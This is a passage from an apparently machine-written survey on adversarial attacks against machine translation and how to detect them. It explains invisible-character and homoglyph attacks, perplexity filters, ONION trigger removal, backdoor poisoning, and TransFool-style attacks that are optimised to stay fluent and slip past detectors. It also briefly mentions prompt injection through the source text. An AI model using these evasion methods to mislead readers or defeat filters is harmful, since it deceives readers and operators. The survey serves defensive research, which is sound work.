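# Detecting adversarial manipulation in machine translation

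## How translation systems are attacked and what a detector has to decide

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one language into another. Shops use it to translate customer reviews, social networks use it to translate posts, and it is increasingly used in medical and legal work, where mistakes can do serious harm. The people who rely on a translation usually cannot read the original. An attacker can exploit this by altering a text so that it still reads naturally in its own language, but the system mistranslates it, drops part of it or changes its tone.

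Some detectors of adversarial manipulation examine the input text, called the source. Others examine the translation, the numbers inside the model, or how the translation changes when the source is slightly altered. Judging these detectors requires some understanding of how a system produces a translation and what an alarm is evidence of.

### One token at a time

A neural translation model first splits the source into tokens: whole words, pieces of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. In the standard design, which Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, set out in compact form, an encoder converts these embeddings into a new set of vectors that also carry information about the surrounding words. A decoder then builds the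 translation. At each step it combines the encoder's vectors with the tokens it has already produced and returns a probability for every token in the target vocabulary. The system picks a likely one, appends it and repeats the step until it produces an end marker. The probability of a whole translation Y, with tokens y₁ to yₘ, given the source X, is therefore a product:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, X)

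Every factor after the first depends on the tokens before it, so one bad early choice can cause errors in the rest of the sentence. Zou and colleagues give an example with a Chinese headline about a suicide bombing in Jerusalem. A typo removed one character from the word for "bombing", and what remained still meant "bombing" to a Chinese reader. The model translated the headline as "eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe".

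Developers used to train such models only for translation. General-purpose language models now do much of the translation. They also produce one token at a time, but they receive the source text in a prompt, next to the instruction to translate it. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that most of the 36 submissions used large language models and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, winning in 14 language pairs. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, covered all 23 translation directions with language models that draft several candidate translations and choose one by comparing them in pairs. An automatic ranking in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation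 Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) puts general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom, though there were no human scores to check it against.

Kocmi and colleagues found that even the best entrants of 2025 struggled with non-standard input, so better systems are not necessarily robust. But most published attack measurements come from older, much smaller models built only for translation, so their exact numbers should not be applied to a 2026 language model.

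### When a changed translation is a failure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the system fail, although a human reader would see little or nothing wrong with it. The idea comes from classifiers, where failure is easy to recognise. If a spam filter catches a message but lets a reworded version through, the filter has failed because the reworded message is still spam.

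Translation has no label for an attacker to flip. Worse, the correct translation changes with the input. Changing one letter of the German "Nacht" (night) gives "nackt" (naked), and "nude" is then a correct translation. Zou and colleagues point to a published "adversarial example" with this defect, in which two men playing on a street corner became two men playing frisbee in the park. The German translation changed a great deal, but it correctly described the new scene.

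Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, turned this objection into a criterion. An adversarial example should be "meaning-preserving on the source side, but meaning-destroying on the target side". To measure it they take two numbers between 0 and 1. One is s, the similarity between the original source and the altered source. The other is d, the relative loss of translation quality:

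d = (quality before − quality after) / quality before

Quality here means similarity to a human reference translation, and d is set to 0 if the altered source produces a better score. The attack succeeds when s + d > 1, or equivalently d > 1 − s, which means that the translation lost more meaning than the source did.

In one French example, the attack scrambled letters in three words of a sentence about lawsuits, and the translation came out as two words of untranslated French. Source similarity (s) was still 0.81 and the relative loss (d) was 0.84, for a total of 1.65. Average totals were much lower. On an older, recurrent French–English model, replacing three words without restriction gave s = 0.743 and d = 0.256, a total just under 1. Swapping letters inside words did slightly less damage to the translation (d = 0.236) but left the source much closer to the original (s = 0.866), for a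 total of 1.10. By this measure, the unrestricted attack damaged the translation mostly by damaging the source.

The criterion is only as reliable as the similarity score it uses. Michel and colleagues compared several automatic scores with human ratings. BLEU, the usual score for the overlap of word sequences between a translation and a reference, correlated with the ratings at 0.415 for French and 0.357 for English. chrF, which uses overlapping character sequences, did better at 0.586 and 0.497, but still matched the ratings only loosely. For example, they list a sentence meaning "It was in July 1969", with two misspelt words, as a failed attack. The relative loss is zero, but the English translation omits the month, which somebody who needed the date would call a serious error.

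The human raters in that work scored sentence pairs from 0 to 5. A 0 meant the sentences were unrelated or meaningless, a 4 meant they had equal meaning but some unnatural expressions, and a 5 meant they had essentially equal meaning and were both well formed. The step from 4 to 5 roughly separates garbled adversarial examples from fluent ones, which read as ordinary, grammatical text in the source language.

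*Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Raina and Gales, 2023) tested how well people spot fluent adversarial texts. For each of four translation models, annotators were given 50 original and 50 altered texts and asked which were which. Their accuracy was between 49% and 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The result deserves some caution because there were only three annotators, and for the German and Russian texts they also had an English version from Google Translate, which can remove the oddities they were looking for. The altered German and Russian sentences printed in the paper contain plain errors of grammatical gender that a careful native speaker would notice. The figures for English sources, 52% and 54%, are more convincing.

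### What attackers want, and where they get in

The crudest attacks aim for general damage, which means making the translation bad in any way. This is easy to achieve. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, made one character edit to every word they could and brought BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, down to between about 4 and 7 for French, German and Czech into English. White-box edits, chosen with full access to the model's parameters, were often not much more harmful than random ones. They concluded that general damage is a poor test of an attacker's strength when the system is so brittle. It is also a poor test of a detector, since edits in every word are obvious without one.

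Other attackers want to make a specific change to the translation. Removing a single word can be enough if the word is "not" or "joking". Inserting one can be worse. In a German example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, a man introduced as a psychotherapist became a psychopath in the English translation. Their success measure for word removal also requires the rest of the translation to stay close to the original translation. This makes detection harder, because a score for the overall quality of the text barely changes.

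An attacker can also try to make the system omit a whole sentence from a translation that still reads smoothly. Other attacks aim to change the tone. Raina and Gales give the example of "I won the competition" becoming "I hardly won the competition", and suggest product reviews and hate speech as applications. In one of their German football reports, a defender "unluckily" put the ball into his own net. After the attack, the adverb was missing from the English, and an automatic sentiment classifier's positive score rose from 8% to 61%. Attacks of this type raised the share of translations with the desired sentiment by more than 30 percentage points on their German–English system and by less than 20 on their Russian–English one. Finally, some attacks leave the meaning alone but make the system produce far more output than the source calls for, which wastes the operator's computing time.

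The damage from one wrong phrase depends on who acts on it. Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate this with a case from October 2017. A Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer on Facebook, with a morning greeting in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation rendered the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and that the bulldozer added to the suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before. The police noticed the mistake during the interrogation and released him.

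This was an accident, as nobody had tampered with the text. Why the system failed is less certain than the research literature suggests. Ebrahimi and colleagues state that it confused two words that differ by one character, and Magid also mentions the single letter. The linguists and Arabic speakers who discussed the case under Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) disagreed. Some favoured the one-letter confusion, another found a rare dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack by morning", and others pointed to the colloquial register of the greeting. The case does establish that a fluent mistranslation of a few words can put a person in custody, and an attacker who could produce one at will would have a dangerous tool.

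Attacks also differ in where they enter the system. In those described above, the attacker leaves the model intact and searches for a text on which it fails when in use. In data poisoning, the attacker plants altered sentence pairs among the millions from which a model learns, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input feature (the trigger) sets off later. A third kind of attack, prompt injection, is possible because language models receive the instruction and the source text in the same input. The source can contain a sentence that the model obeys instead of translating. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) also lists odder attacks, some that exploit hardware faults and others in which meaningless input yields a malicious translation.

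Where a defender has to look depends largely on where the attack enters the system. Checking incoming text cannot find a backdoor triggered by an ordinary name, and auditing the training data does not help against an adversarial sentence written after training.

### Scores, thresholds and perplexity

A detector gives each source or translation a suspicion score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of manipulated items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean items it flags. Moving the threshold changes both rates, so a detector can't be judged on either one alone. For example, a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%.

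A common score for source text is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ (in practice, tokens) it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)] )

A language model might assign the four words of "The shop closes early" the probabilities 0.1, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.2, each given the words before it. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 3.91, 1.39 and 1.61, which average 2.30. The exponential of that average is 10, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

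If an attacker replaces "early" with a word that makes no sense there and has a probability of 0.00002, perplexity jumps to 100. If the attacker instead replaces "closes" with "shuts", which has a probability of 0.1, and the other values stay the same, perplexity rises only to about 12.6. A threshold of 50 therefore catches the nonsense word but misses the synonym. Attackers exploit this weakness, and the average inside the formula is one of the quantities that the attack of Sadrizadeh and colleagues keeps low while it searches for damaging changes.

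Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random manipulated item above a random clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Suppose four clean texts have perplexities of 12, 18, 25 and 90, and two manipulated ones have 40 and 150. The manipulated text scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of a manipulated and a clean text, so the AUROC is 0.875. With the threshold at 30, the detector catches both manipulated texts but raises a false alarm on one of the four clean ones. At 100, it raises no false alarms but misses one of the two manipulated texts.

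The clean text at 90 is a realistic case, because language models assign low probability to slang, typing errors and lists of product codes. In designing an attack, Raina and Gales capped the perplexity of their altered sentences at 1.5 times the dataset average. They argue that the cap cannot be much stricter, since genuine tweets and reviews are full of grammatical errors. A defender's threshold has to allow for the same errors from honest writers.

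### Wrong, or meant to be wrong

Whether a translation is wrong and whether someone intended it to be wrong are separate questions, though much of the literature treats them as one. The 2017 arrest followed from an error nobody intended. An attack can also fail to produce the intended error, and the average scores reported by Michel and colleagues suggest that this is common.

Each family of detectors addresses the two questions differently. Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is from the source and translation alone. It is the clearest example of a method for detecting errors, but its scores don't show how an error came about. WMT (2026) runs a yearly quality estimation task in which participants predict a score for each source-translation pair and the organisers compare these predictions with human judgments.

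| Family of detectors | Is the translation wrong? | Did someone intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the source text (characters, rare words, perplexity) | No direct evidence: the translation plays no part | Some, if the oddity rarely happens by accident, such as a look-alike letter from another alphabet |
| The model's internal signals | Indirect: unusual values often go with poor translations | Little: dialect and tampering can look alike |
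| Translating back, or re-translating altered sources | Indirect: disagreement suggests an error somewhere | Little |
| Search for triggers in a poisoned model | Only for texts that contain the trigger | Strong, if the search turns up a trigger with a fixed effect |
| Quality estimation and comparison of translation with source | Direct | None |
| Checks for prompt injection | Little: the model may have ignored the instruction | Strong, except where a text merely quotes such an instruction |

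Published detection rates are comparable only if the studies count the same kind of text as a positive. The same detector can get different scores on the same data depending on whether a study counts every altered text or only those whose translations were damaged. Under the first definition, flagging an attack that did no harm counts as a success.

The distinction between error and intent also matters when people act on an alarm. A reader deciding whether to rely on a translation needs to know whether it is wrong, and can ask a human translator when in doubt. A platform deciding whether to suspend an account needs to know whether someone meant to manipulate the translation, since a false alarm could punish an innocent person. The 2017 greeting shows the danger of confusing the two questions. One commenter on Language Log suspected that the word is more common in speech than in formal Arabic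 and so might have been missing from the translation software's training texts. If so, a check for rare words could well have flagged the post, and an officer who took the flag as a sign of tampering would have wrongly suspected the same man again.

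## Checks on the source text: characters, rare words and perplexity

A detector that reads only the source text can run before translation begins. It needs no access to the translation model, so a company that buys translations from an outside provider can use it, and the simplest versions take almost no computing time. However, it can only look for traces that an attacker's edits leave in the text, and different kinds of edits leave different traces.

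### Characters that readers cannot see

Computers store text as a sequence of numbers called code points. Unicode, the standard for nearly all modern text, assigns a code point to every letter, digit and symbol, and to control characters that only affect how the surrounding text is displayed. A translation model receives the code points rather than the displayed text, so two sentences that look identical on a screen can be different inputs.

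Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, sorted the attacks that exploit this gap into four classes.

| Class | What a reader sees | What the model receives | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Nothing, since the character has no width | An extra character, often inside a word | Search for a fixed list of such characters |
| Look-alike letters (homoglyphs) | An ordinary word | A word with, say, a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "a" | Look for words that mix alphabets |
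| Reordering marks | Text in the normal order | The characters in another order, plus the marks | Work out the displayed order and compare it with the stored one |
| Deletion characters | Text without the deleted characters | The deleted characters as well, plus the control characters | Flag any backspace or delete character |

An invisible character inside a word changes how the system splits the source into tokens. The word no longer matches its entry in the vocabulary, so the model receives several shorter pieces instead. Many older models also replace the invisible character with a token for unknown input. Boucher and colleagues show the effect on the sentence "And I think about my father", which an English–French model translated perfectly, with a BLEU score of 100. Adding one invisible character lowered the score to 19.3. With two, the score was 12.4 and the translation included "masse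 adipeuse", or body fat, presumably because the model received "father" in pieces, one of which was "fat". With five, the score was 0.9 and the translation was mostly the word "Et" repeated dozens of times.

Their main translation experiment used 500 sentences and the same published Facebook model, with up to five alterations per sentence. All four classes of alteration lowered BLEU, and more alterations lowered it further. The alterations can also slow a system down, and reordering marks caused the largest slowdown. Boucher and colleagues then attacked two commercial services, Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translator, with 20 short sentences each. The sample is small, but sentences altered to attack one service also worsened the other's translations, so an attacker may not need to experiment on the target system.

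Criminals were using invisible characters before researchers tried them on translation. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security firm Avanan discovered phishing messages in late 2018 that had got past Microsoft Office 365's filters with zero-width characters inside their malicious links. The paper identifies 24 such characters that an attacker could use.

In the 2021 experiments, invisible characters had no effect on three models built for tasks other than translation. Boucher and colleagues suspect that the models' tokenisers ignore these characters or that the characters appeared in the training data. Many current language models can represent any character as a series of bytes, so they don't need a token for unknown input. An invisible character can still break up a familiar word, but the 2021 scores are weak evidence of how much this harms a translation system in 2026.

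### What normalisation repairs and what it can destroy

A defender can clean up odd characters instead of flagging them. Unicode defines several normalisation forms, which convert different encodings of the same text into one. For example, "é" can be a single code point, or an "e" followed by a code point for the accent. The mildest common form, NFC, uses the single code point and is safe for almost all text. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces special variants of characters, such as the wide Latin letters found in Japanese text, with plain ones. This loses information. For example, 10² becomes 102, so the defence itself can cause a mistranslation in a technical document.

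Neither form is enough against the attacks above, because both leave zero-width characters in place and correctly treat a Latin "a" and its Cyrillic lookalike as different letters. A defender therefore has to add further steps, which affect some languages much more than others.

Stripping every zero-width character is harmless in most English text but can damage text in other languages, as well as emoji. As *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains in a study of similar attacks on program code, the zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. Persian writers need it in everyday words, for instance between the present-tense prefix "mi-" and the rest of the verb. Removing it fuses the two parts into a misspelling. Khmer has no spaces between words, and many writers mark the boundaries with zero-width spaces. Several South Asian scripts use a zero-width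 joiner to select the right letter shape, and the same character joins simpler emoji to form many others. In Arabic and Hebrew, direction marks keep telephone numbers and foreign names in the correct order.

A filter designed around English would wrongly flag much ordinary Persian and Khmer writing. A more careful rule takes the script into account, allowing a non-joiner between two Persian letters but not in the middle of an English word. This gives an attacker more places to hide non-joiners in Persian than in English. Even in English, an invisible character does not prove intent, since people pick them up when they copy text from websites and word processors. Backspace characters are more suspicious. Most programs do not copy deleted text, so an attacker generally has to submit the raw code points directly, and Boucher and colleagues suspect that there are few legitimate reasons for a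 translation model to receive them.

Look-alike letters are the hardest class to clean. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that are meant to look identical and another of characters that people commonly confuse, but neither list can be used on its own to determine which character is correct in a given word. A Cyrillic letter that is wrong in an English word may be correct in a Russian one, so the filter has to identify the language of each word. Mixed alphabets within a word are a good sign of tampering, but checking for them misses short words made up entirely of look-alikes.

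Boucher and colleagues also tested a defence that covers all four classes. It draws the text as an image, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and passes the result to the translation model, which then receives roughly what a person would see. On the 500 altered sentences, this stopped every attack with invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those with look-alikes. But the OCR software sometimes misread clean text, which lowered BLEU on unaltered sentences by 6.2%. This drop may well be larger for scripts that OCR software reads less reliably than Latin. OCR software can also be compromised. *Invisible Threats* (2023) studies OCR models with a backdoor that makes them add invisible characters to their output, which is a reason to strip such characters after the OCR step as well.

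OCR can also serve as a detector. If the recognised text differs from the stored text by more than a few characters, the source probably contains invisible or disguised characters. A person can then review the difference while the original text goes to the translator, which preserves legitimate characters such as superscripts and the zero-width non-joiners used in Persian.

### Typing errors

None of these steps removes ordinary typing errors, because the errors are visible and OCR reproduces them. The natural check is to look up each word in a dictionary with a spelling checker. The share of unknown words can then serve as a suspicion score.

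This works well against many published attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a character edit only if the resulting word was absent from the model's vocabulary, so their altered sentences should be easy to spot. The altered German word that caused "psychotherapist" to be translated as "psychopath" contained a digit and several misplaced letters, and any spelling checker would have flagged it.

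But a dictionary check misses errors that produce another real word, such as "nackt" for "Nacht", or the shortened Chinese word for "bombing". It also flags a lot of unmanipulated text, including surnames, names of new products, dialect, and compounds that German speakers make up as needed.

Correcting a misspelling is harder than noticing it. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite work by Belinkov and Bisk (2018) in which translation systems remained vulnerable even after a spelling checker had corrected the source. One reason is that a misspelling can be equally close to two words, as "Thuesday" is one edit away from both "Tuesday" and "Thursday". If the checker picks the wrong one, the translation will be fluent but give the wrong day, and the misspelling that was the only sign of a problem will be gone. A defender who uses a spelling checker should keep the original text and record what the checker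 changed.

Grammar checkers can catch some errors that a dictionary misses. "Nackt" is an adjective, so it leaves many sentences without a noun where they need one. Grammar software also looks for gender errors like those in Raina and Gales's German examples. However, people writing in a second language make the same errors, so a grammar score is better evidence of the writer's command of the language than of tampering. Grammar checkers also miss attacks that replace one word with another that fits the sentence equally well.

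### Rare words, and words that are too common

A synonym is in the dictionary and usually fits the grammar, but it may be rarer than the word it replaced. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues measured this difference in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), which studied attacks on classifiers that label English film reviews positive or negative. They took the natural logarithm of each word's count in the classifier's training data. In one attack on IMDb reviews, these logarithms averaged 6.5 for the replaced words and 3.7 for their substitutes, or roughly 665 occurrences against 40.

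The main cause seems to be that common words tend to have rarer synonyms, rather than the attacker's search for damaging words. When Mozes and colleagues replaced words with random synonyms from a thesaurus, the average fell even further, from 7.6 to 3.4. An honest writer who relies on a thesaurus could therefore leave the same trace.

Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution, tries to undo the replacement. It picks out every word whose frequency is below a threshold and collects similar words from a thesaurus and from the word's neighbours in embedding space. It then replaces each rare word with the most frequent of these candidates, provided that the candidate is more common than the original. Finally, it runs the classifier on both versions. If f(X) is the classifier's confidence in its verdict on the original text X, and f(X′) its confidence in the same verdict on the rewritten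 text X′, the detector flags the text when

f(X) − f(X′) > γ

where γ is a second threshold that controls the false-alarm rate.

In one example, a classifier labeled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. An attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the classifier then labeled the review negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector restored the two original words, which returned the label to positive with 99.9% confidence.

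Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that the detector flagged no more than 10% of clean validation texts. On the IMDb reviews, it caught between 76.4% and 92.0% of successful attacks on a classifier built from the language model RoBERTa, depending on the attack, with a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. On SST-2, a second dataset of film reviews, it caught between 57.0% and 74.7%, with 11.4% false alarms. It outperformed DISP, a detector that uses two neural networks to find and repair altered words, in most comparisons. However, the frequency threshold had been tuned on examples from one of the attacks, and a real defender may not have such examples.

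An attacker can respond by choosing only substitutes that are as common as the words they replace. In a preliminary experiment, this restriction weakened the attacks considerably because fewer substitutes were available. Mozes and colleagues leave open whether their detector would catch the attacks that still succeeded.

In *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity*, Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019) found the opposite pattern. They studied attacks in which a neural network paraphrased the whole sentence with a different structure instead of swapping single words. The paraphrases tended to use common words. For example, a human reviewer's "knee-jerk reactions" became "various responses". In a large collection of web text, "responses" appears about 19 million times, compared with 7 million for "reactions".

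Their detector combines four groups of measurements:

- how close the words of a sentence are to one another in embedding space, as a rough measure of coherence;
- how frequent its words are, calculated separately for nouns, verbs and other parts of speech;
- how long the sentence is and how often it repeats a phrase immediately, which paraphrasing networks sometimes do by mistake;
- which sequences of up to three parts of speech it contains.

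A classifier trained on these measurements was 82.0% accurate, compared with 77.0% for the best earlier method. Its equal error rate was 18.4%, meaning that at one threshold it missed 18.4% of manipulated texts and wrongly flagged 18.4% of clean ones.

The test used 1,489 human sentences and 1,489 paraphrases that had each changed a sentiment classifier's prediction. It contained no harmless paraphrases, so the detector may have learned to recognise machine-written text in general. If so, it could wrongly flag text from the many honest people who now use a language model to polish their writing.

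Both detectors were built for English sentiment classifiers, and their results don't show how well they would work for translation. The text-complexity features need only the source, so they would be easy to try. Frequency-guided substitution is harder to transfer because it looks for a drop in the classifier's confidence in a label, and a translation has no such label. The detector would have to compare two translations instead, which would make it a form of re-translation. Word counts are also less informative in languages such as Finnish and Turkish, where a common verb has many forms, most of them rare.

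The two papers also differ on what a suspicious text looks like. A detector that flags rare words would catch thesaurus attacks but would tend to rate the paraphrases of Nguyen-Son and colleagues as less suspicious than the originals.

### Perplexity of a whole text and of a window

A word-frequency check can flag a rare word such as "odoriferous", but it ignores context, so it misses a common word such as "seven" used where it makes no sense. Perplexity takes context into account by averaging how improbable each token is given the tokens before it.

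The simplest detector calculates one perplexity for the whole source text and flags the text if the perplexity is above a threshold. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, this detector can miss a few nonsense tokens in a long text. Suppose that an ordinary token has a negative log-probability of 3 and a nonsense token one of 12 (both numbers are invented). A clean text of ordinary tokens then has a perplexity of about 20, whatever its length. If one of ten tokens is nonsense, the average rises to 3.9 and the perplexity to about 49. If one of a hundred is nonsense, the average is only 3.09 and the perplexity about 22, which is too close to 20 for any sensible threshold to separate them.

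A sliding window avoids this dilution. The detector calculates the average over tokens 1 to 10, then over tokens 2 to 11, and so on, and uses the highest result as the text's score. The nonsense token in the long text now produces a window with a perplexity of 49, the same as in the short text. The detector should still calculate each token's probability from all the preceding text and use the window only for averaging, because otherwise the first tokens in every window look improbable for lack of context.

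A long text contains many windows, and any one of them can cause a false alarm. If a clean stretch of ten tokens exceeds the threshold 1% of the time, a text with ten separate stretches will do so almost 10% of the time, assuming the stretches are independent. A defender has to raise the threshold to compensate and will then miss milder oddities. A shorter window is more sensitive to a single word, but also to every unusual name. A window helps only if the manipulation is concentrated in one place and makes that place less predictable.

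All these scores depend on the language model that supplies the probabilities. It has to fit both the source language and the kind of writing being checked. A model trained mainly on news will assign low probabilities throughout a chat message.

### ONION: deleting one word at a time

A high perplexity shows that something in a sentence is odd, but not which word is responsible. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for finding that word, designed to catch backdoor triggers. A trigger word is often unrelated to its surroundings, so removing it should make the sentence much more predictable.

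ONION first calculates the perplexity p₀ of the full sentence. It then deletes the first word, calculates the perplexity of what remains, puts the word back, and does the same with every other word. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. If the score exceeds a threshold, ONION removes the word before the sentence reaches the model. A sentence of 30 words requires 31 calculations, so a small language model is usual. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), which follows the original set-up, uses the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

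Suppose the sentence "The bakery opens zorvel at seven", where "zorvel" is a made-up word, has a perplexity of 310. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---:|---:|
| The | 345 | −35 |
| bakery | 330 | −20 |
| opens | 352 | −42 |
| zorvel | 48 | 262 |
| at | 338 | −28 |
| seven | 296 | 14 |

Most scores are negative because removing an ordinary word makes the sentence harder to predict. But removing "zorvel" lowers perplexity from 310 to 48. A score threshold of 50 removes only this word and leaves "The bakery opens at seven".

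With a threshold of 0, ONION would also delete "seven", and the translation would omit the bakery's opening time. At −30, it would delete "bakery" and "at" as well, leaving only "The opens". Both thresholds fall within the range that *MSDT* (2022) gives for ONION, −100 to 0, although real scores are on a different scale from the invented ones here. *WeDef* (2022) set the threshold using held-out labelled examples.

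ONION was made for classifiers, and deleting a few innocent words from a film review seldom changes whether it is positive. In translation, every wrongly deleted word is an omission. The words most at risk are those a small language model predicts poorly, such as surnames, drug names and figures, which are often what the reader most needs. For translation, it is safer to leave the source unchanged and use the highest word score in the sentence to decide whether to flag it. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* similarly turns ONION into a score for the whole input.

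The method also depends on a single word being responsible for the high perplexity. In *BadPre* (2021), ONION restored the model's normal accuracy when sentences contained one trigger word, but left most sentences with more than one trigger uncleaned. If a sentence contains two nonsense words, deleting one still leaves the perplexity high. ONION is even less suited to manipulation that consists of a sentence structure or a style, where there is no particular word to delete. It also had low recall against the backdoors in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), and a version using a German GPT-2 failed to stop an attack on translation data in *Two-in-One* (2023).

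### Results from 2026

Researchers still use ONION as a standard test for new attacks, but its protection is very uneven. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) applied it to several backdoors in language models and measured how often each attack still succeeded after ONION had cleaned the input. On AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, the CBA attack succeeded between 25.75% and 49.63% of the time, depending on the model. Sleeper still succeeded 100% of the time, and Paraesthesia at least 98.25%. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, CBA's success rate varied even more between models, from 1.60% to 50.20%. These are again classification tasks, and the figures measure attack success after cleaning, not ONION's detection rate.

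Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested whether perplexity can detect manipulated documents. They studied systems that search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. They calculated each document's perplexity with the language model Llama-2-7B and checked how well it separated manipulated documents from clean ones.

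On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the AUROC was 0.548, hardly better than chance. On HotpotQA, where an answer requires several pieces of information, it was 0.760, but the paper reports that practical thresholds would still have flagged many clean documents. On FiQA, which deals with financial advice, it was 0.197.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank clean documents as more suspicious than manipulated ones. On FiQA, a randomly chosen manipulated document has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one only about 20% of the time. Flagging documents with high perplexity would therefore catch mostly clean ones and miss most manipulated ones.

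The detector has still detected a real difference, and reversing the score would raise the AUROC on FiQA to 1 − 0.197 = 0.803. But the same reversal would lower the AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.760 to 0.240. A defender would have to know in advance which direction is right for a given kind of text, which requires examples of the attack.

These results come from whole documents that language models had written for a question-answering system. Detecting one nonsense word in a short sentence is a much easier task, and the results don't show that perplexity fails at it. They do agree with Nguyen-Son and colleagues' 2019 finding that manipulated text written by a machine can be more conventional than what people write. Flagging unusually low perplexity as well as high would catch some of these texts, but it would also flag standard contract clauses, safety notices and form letters, which are predictable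 because their wording is so widely reused.

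## Why fluent adversarial sentences pass those checks

Perplexity, word counts and grammar scores measure how ordinary a source text looks. They catch many older attacks, which left strange words or spellings in the text. But an attacker can calculate the same scores before submitting a text and discard every version that looks strange.

A fluency filter usually leaves an attacker plenty of versions of a sentence to try. Suppose five words in a sentence each have three usable synonyms. Counting the original words, that gives 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. If the filter passes 300 of these and the translation system badly mistranslates 2% of the 300, the attacker still has six to choose from. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. The filter scores how probable the source sentence is, and that score does little to predict which of the probable sentences the system will mistranslate.

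### Fluency as part of the attack's objective

TransFool, the 2023 attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, searches for an altered source that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L_adv + α × L_sim + β × L_LM

The weights α and β control how much the second and third terms count. The terms themselves are:

- L_adv, the average log-probability that the translation model assigns to the tokens of the correct translation. A very negative value means that the model considers the correct translation improbable.
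- L_sim, the average distance between each original token and its replacement, measured in a language model's embedding space. Unchanged tokens have a distance of zero, so this term favours few and small changes.
- L_LM, the average negative log-probability of the altered source under a language model.

The exponential of L_LM is perplexity, so the attack lowers the same quantity that a perplexity filter compares with its threshold. The attacker doesn't need the defender's language model. Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained their own model with the GPT-2 architecture for the attack, then measured the perplexity of the results with the separate large version of GPT-2. The two models are related, though, so the test does not show how well low perplexity carries over to a very different model.

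An attack counted as successful if it cut the BLEU score of a sentence's translation by more than half. The table compares TransFool with kNN, an attack by Michel and colleagues that replaces words with their neighbours in embedding space. The target in each case is a Marian model, a small open system built only for translation.

| From English into | TransFool: success | TransFool: perplexity | kNN: success | kNN: perplexity |
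|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 69.4% | 182 | 36.5% | 390 |
| German | 69.5% | 166 | 39.2% | 442 |
| Chinese | 73.8% | 102 | 31.1% | 180 |

The more fluent attack was also the more successful one here, even though requiring fluency might be expected to weaken an attack. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the fluency term may not explain the difference in success. TransFool changed between 12% and 14% of the tokens in these sentences.

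In one of the printed examples, the attack changes a single word, replacing "Oregon" with "Quebec". The original sentence calls Oregon "the most eager" and adds that it is enlisting 5,000 drivers in the country's biggest experiment. After the change, the French translation said that Quebec was part of the experiment and had 5,000 drivers, but left out that it was the most eager. The altered English is grammatical and contains no rare words. It states a different fact from the original, so Quebec belongs in the translation and the only error is the omission.

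The attacker doesn't need the target system's parameters either. Sadrizadeh and colleagues developed altered sentences on a Marian model and used them against mBART50, a larger multilingual system, with only 23 to 36 trial translations per sentence. Between 63% and 70% of the attacks succeeded. Sentences developed on an English–German model also worked against English–French models about 61% of the time. The fluency part of the search needs no access to the target because it depends only on the source.

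### Hiding a whole sentence

A later attack applies a similar objective to omissions. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, joined two sentences with one extra word, chosen so that the system translates the first sentence and ignores the second. The objective is to make the translation of the whole text as close as possible to the translation of the first sentence alone, on the condition that

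L_LM(first sentence + joining word + second sentence) < limit

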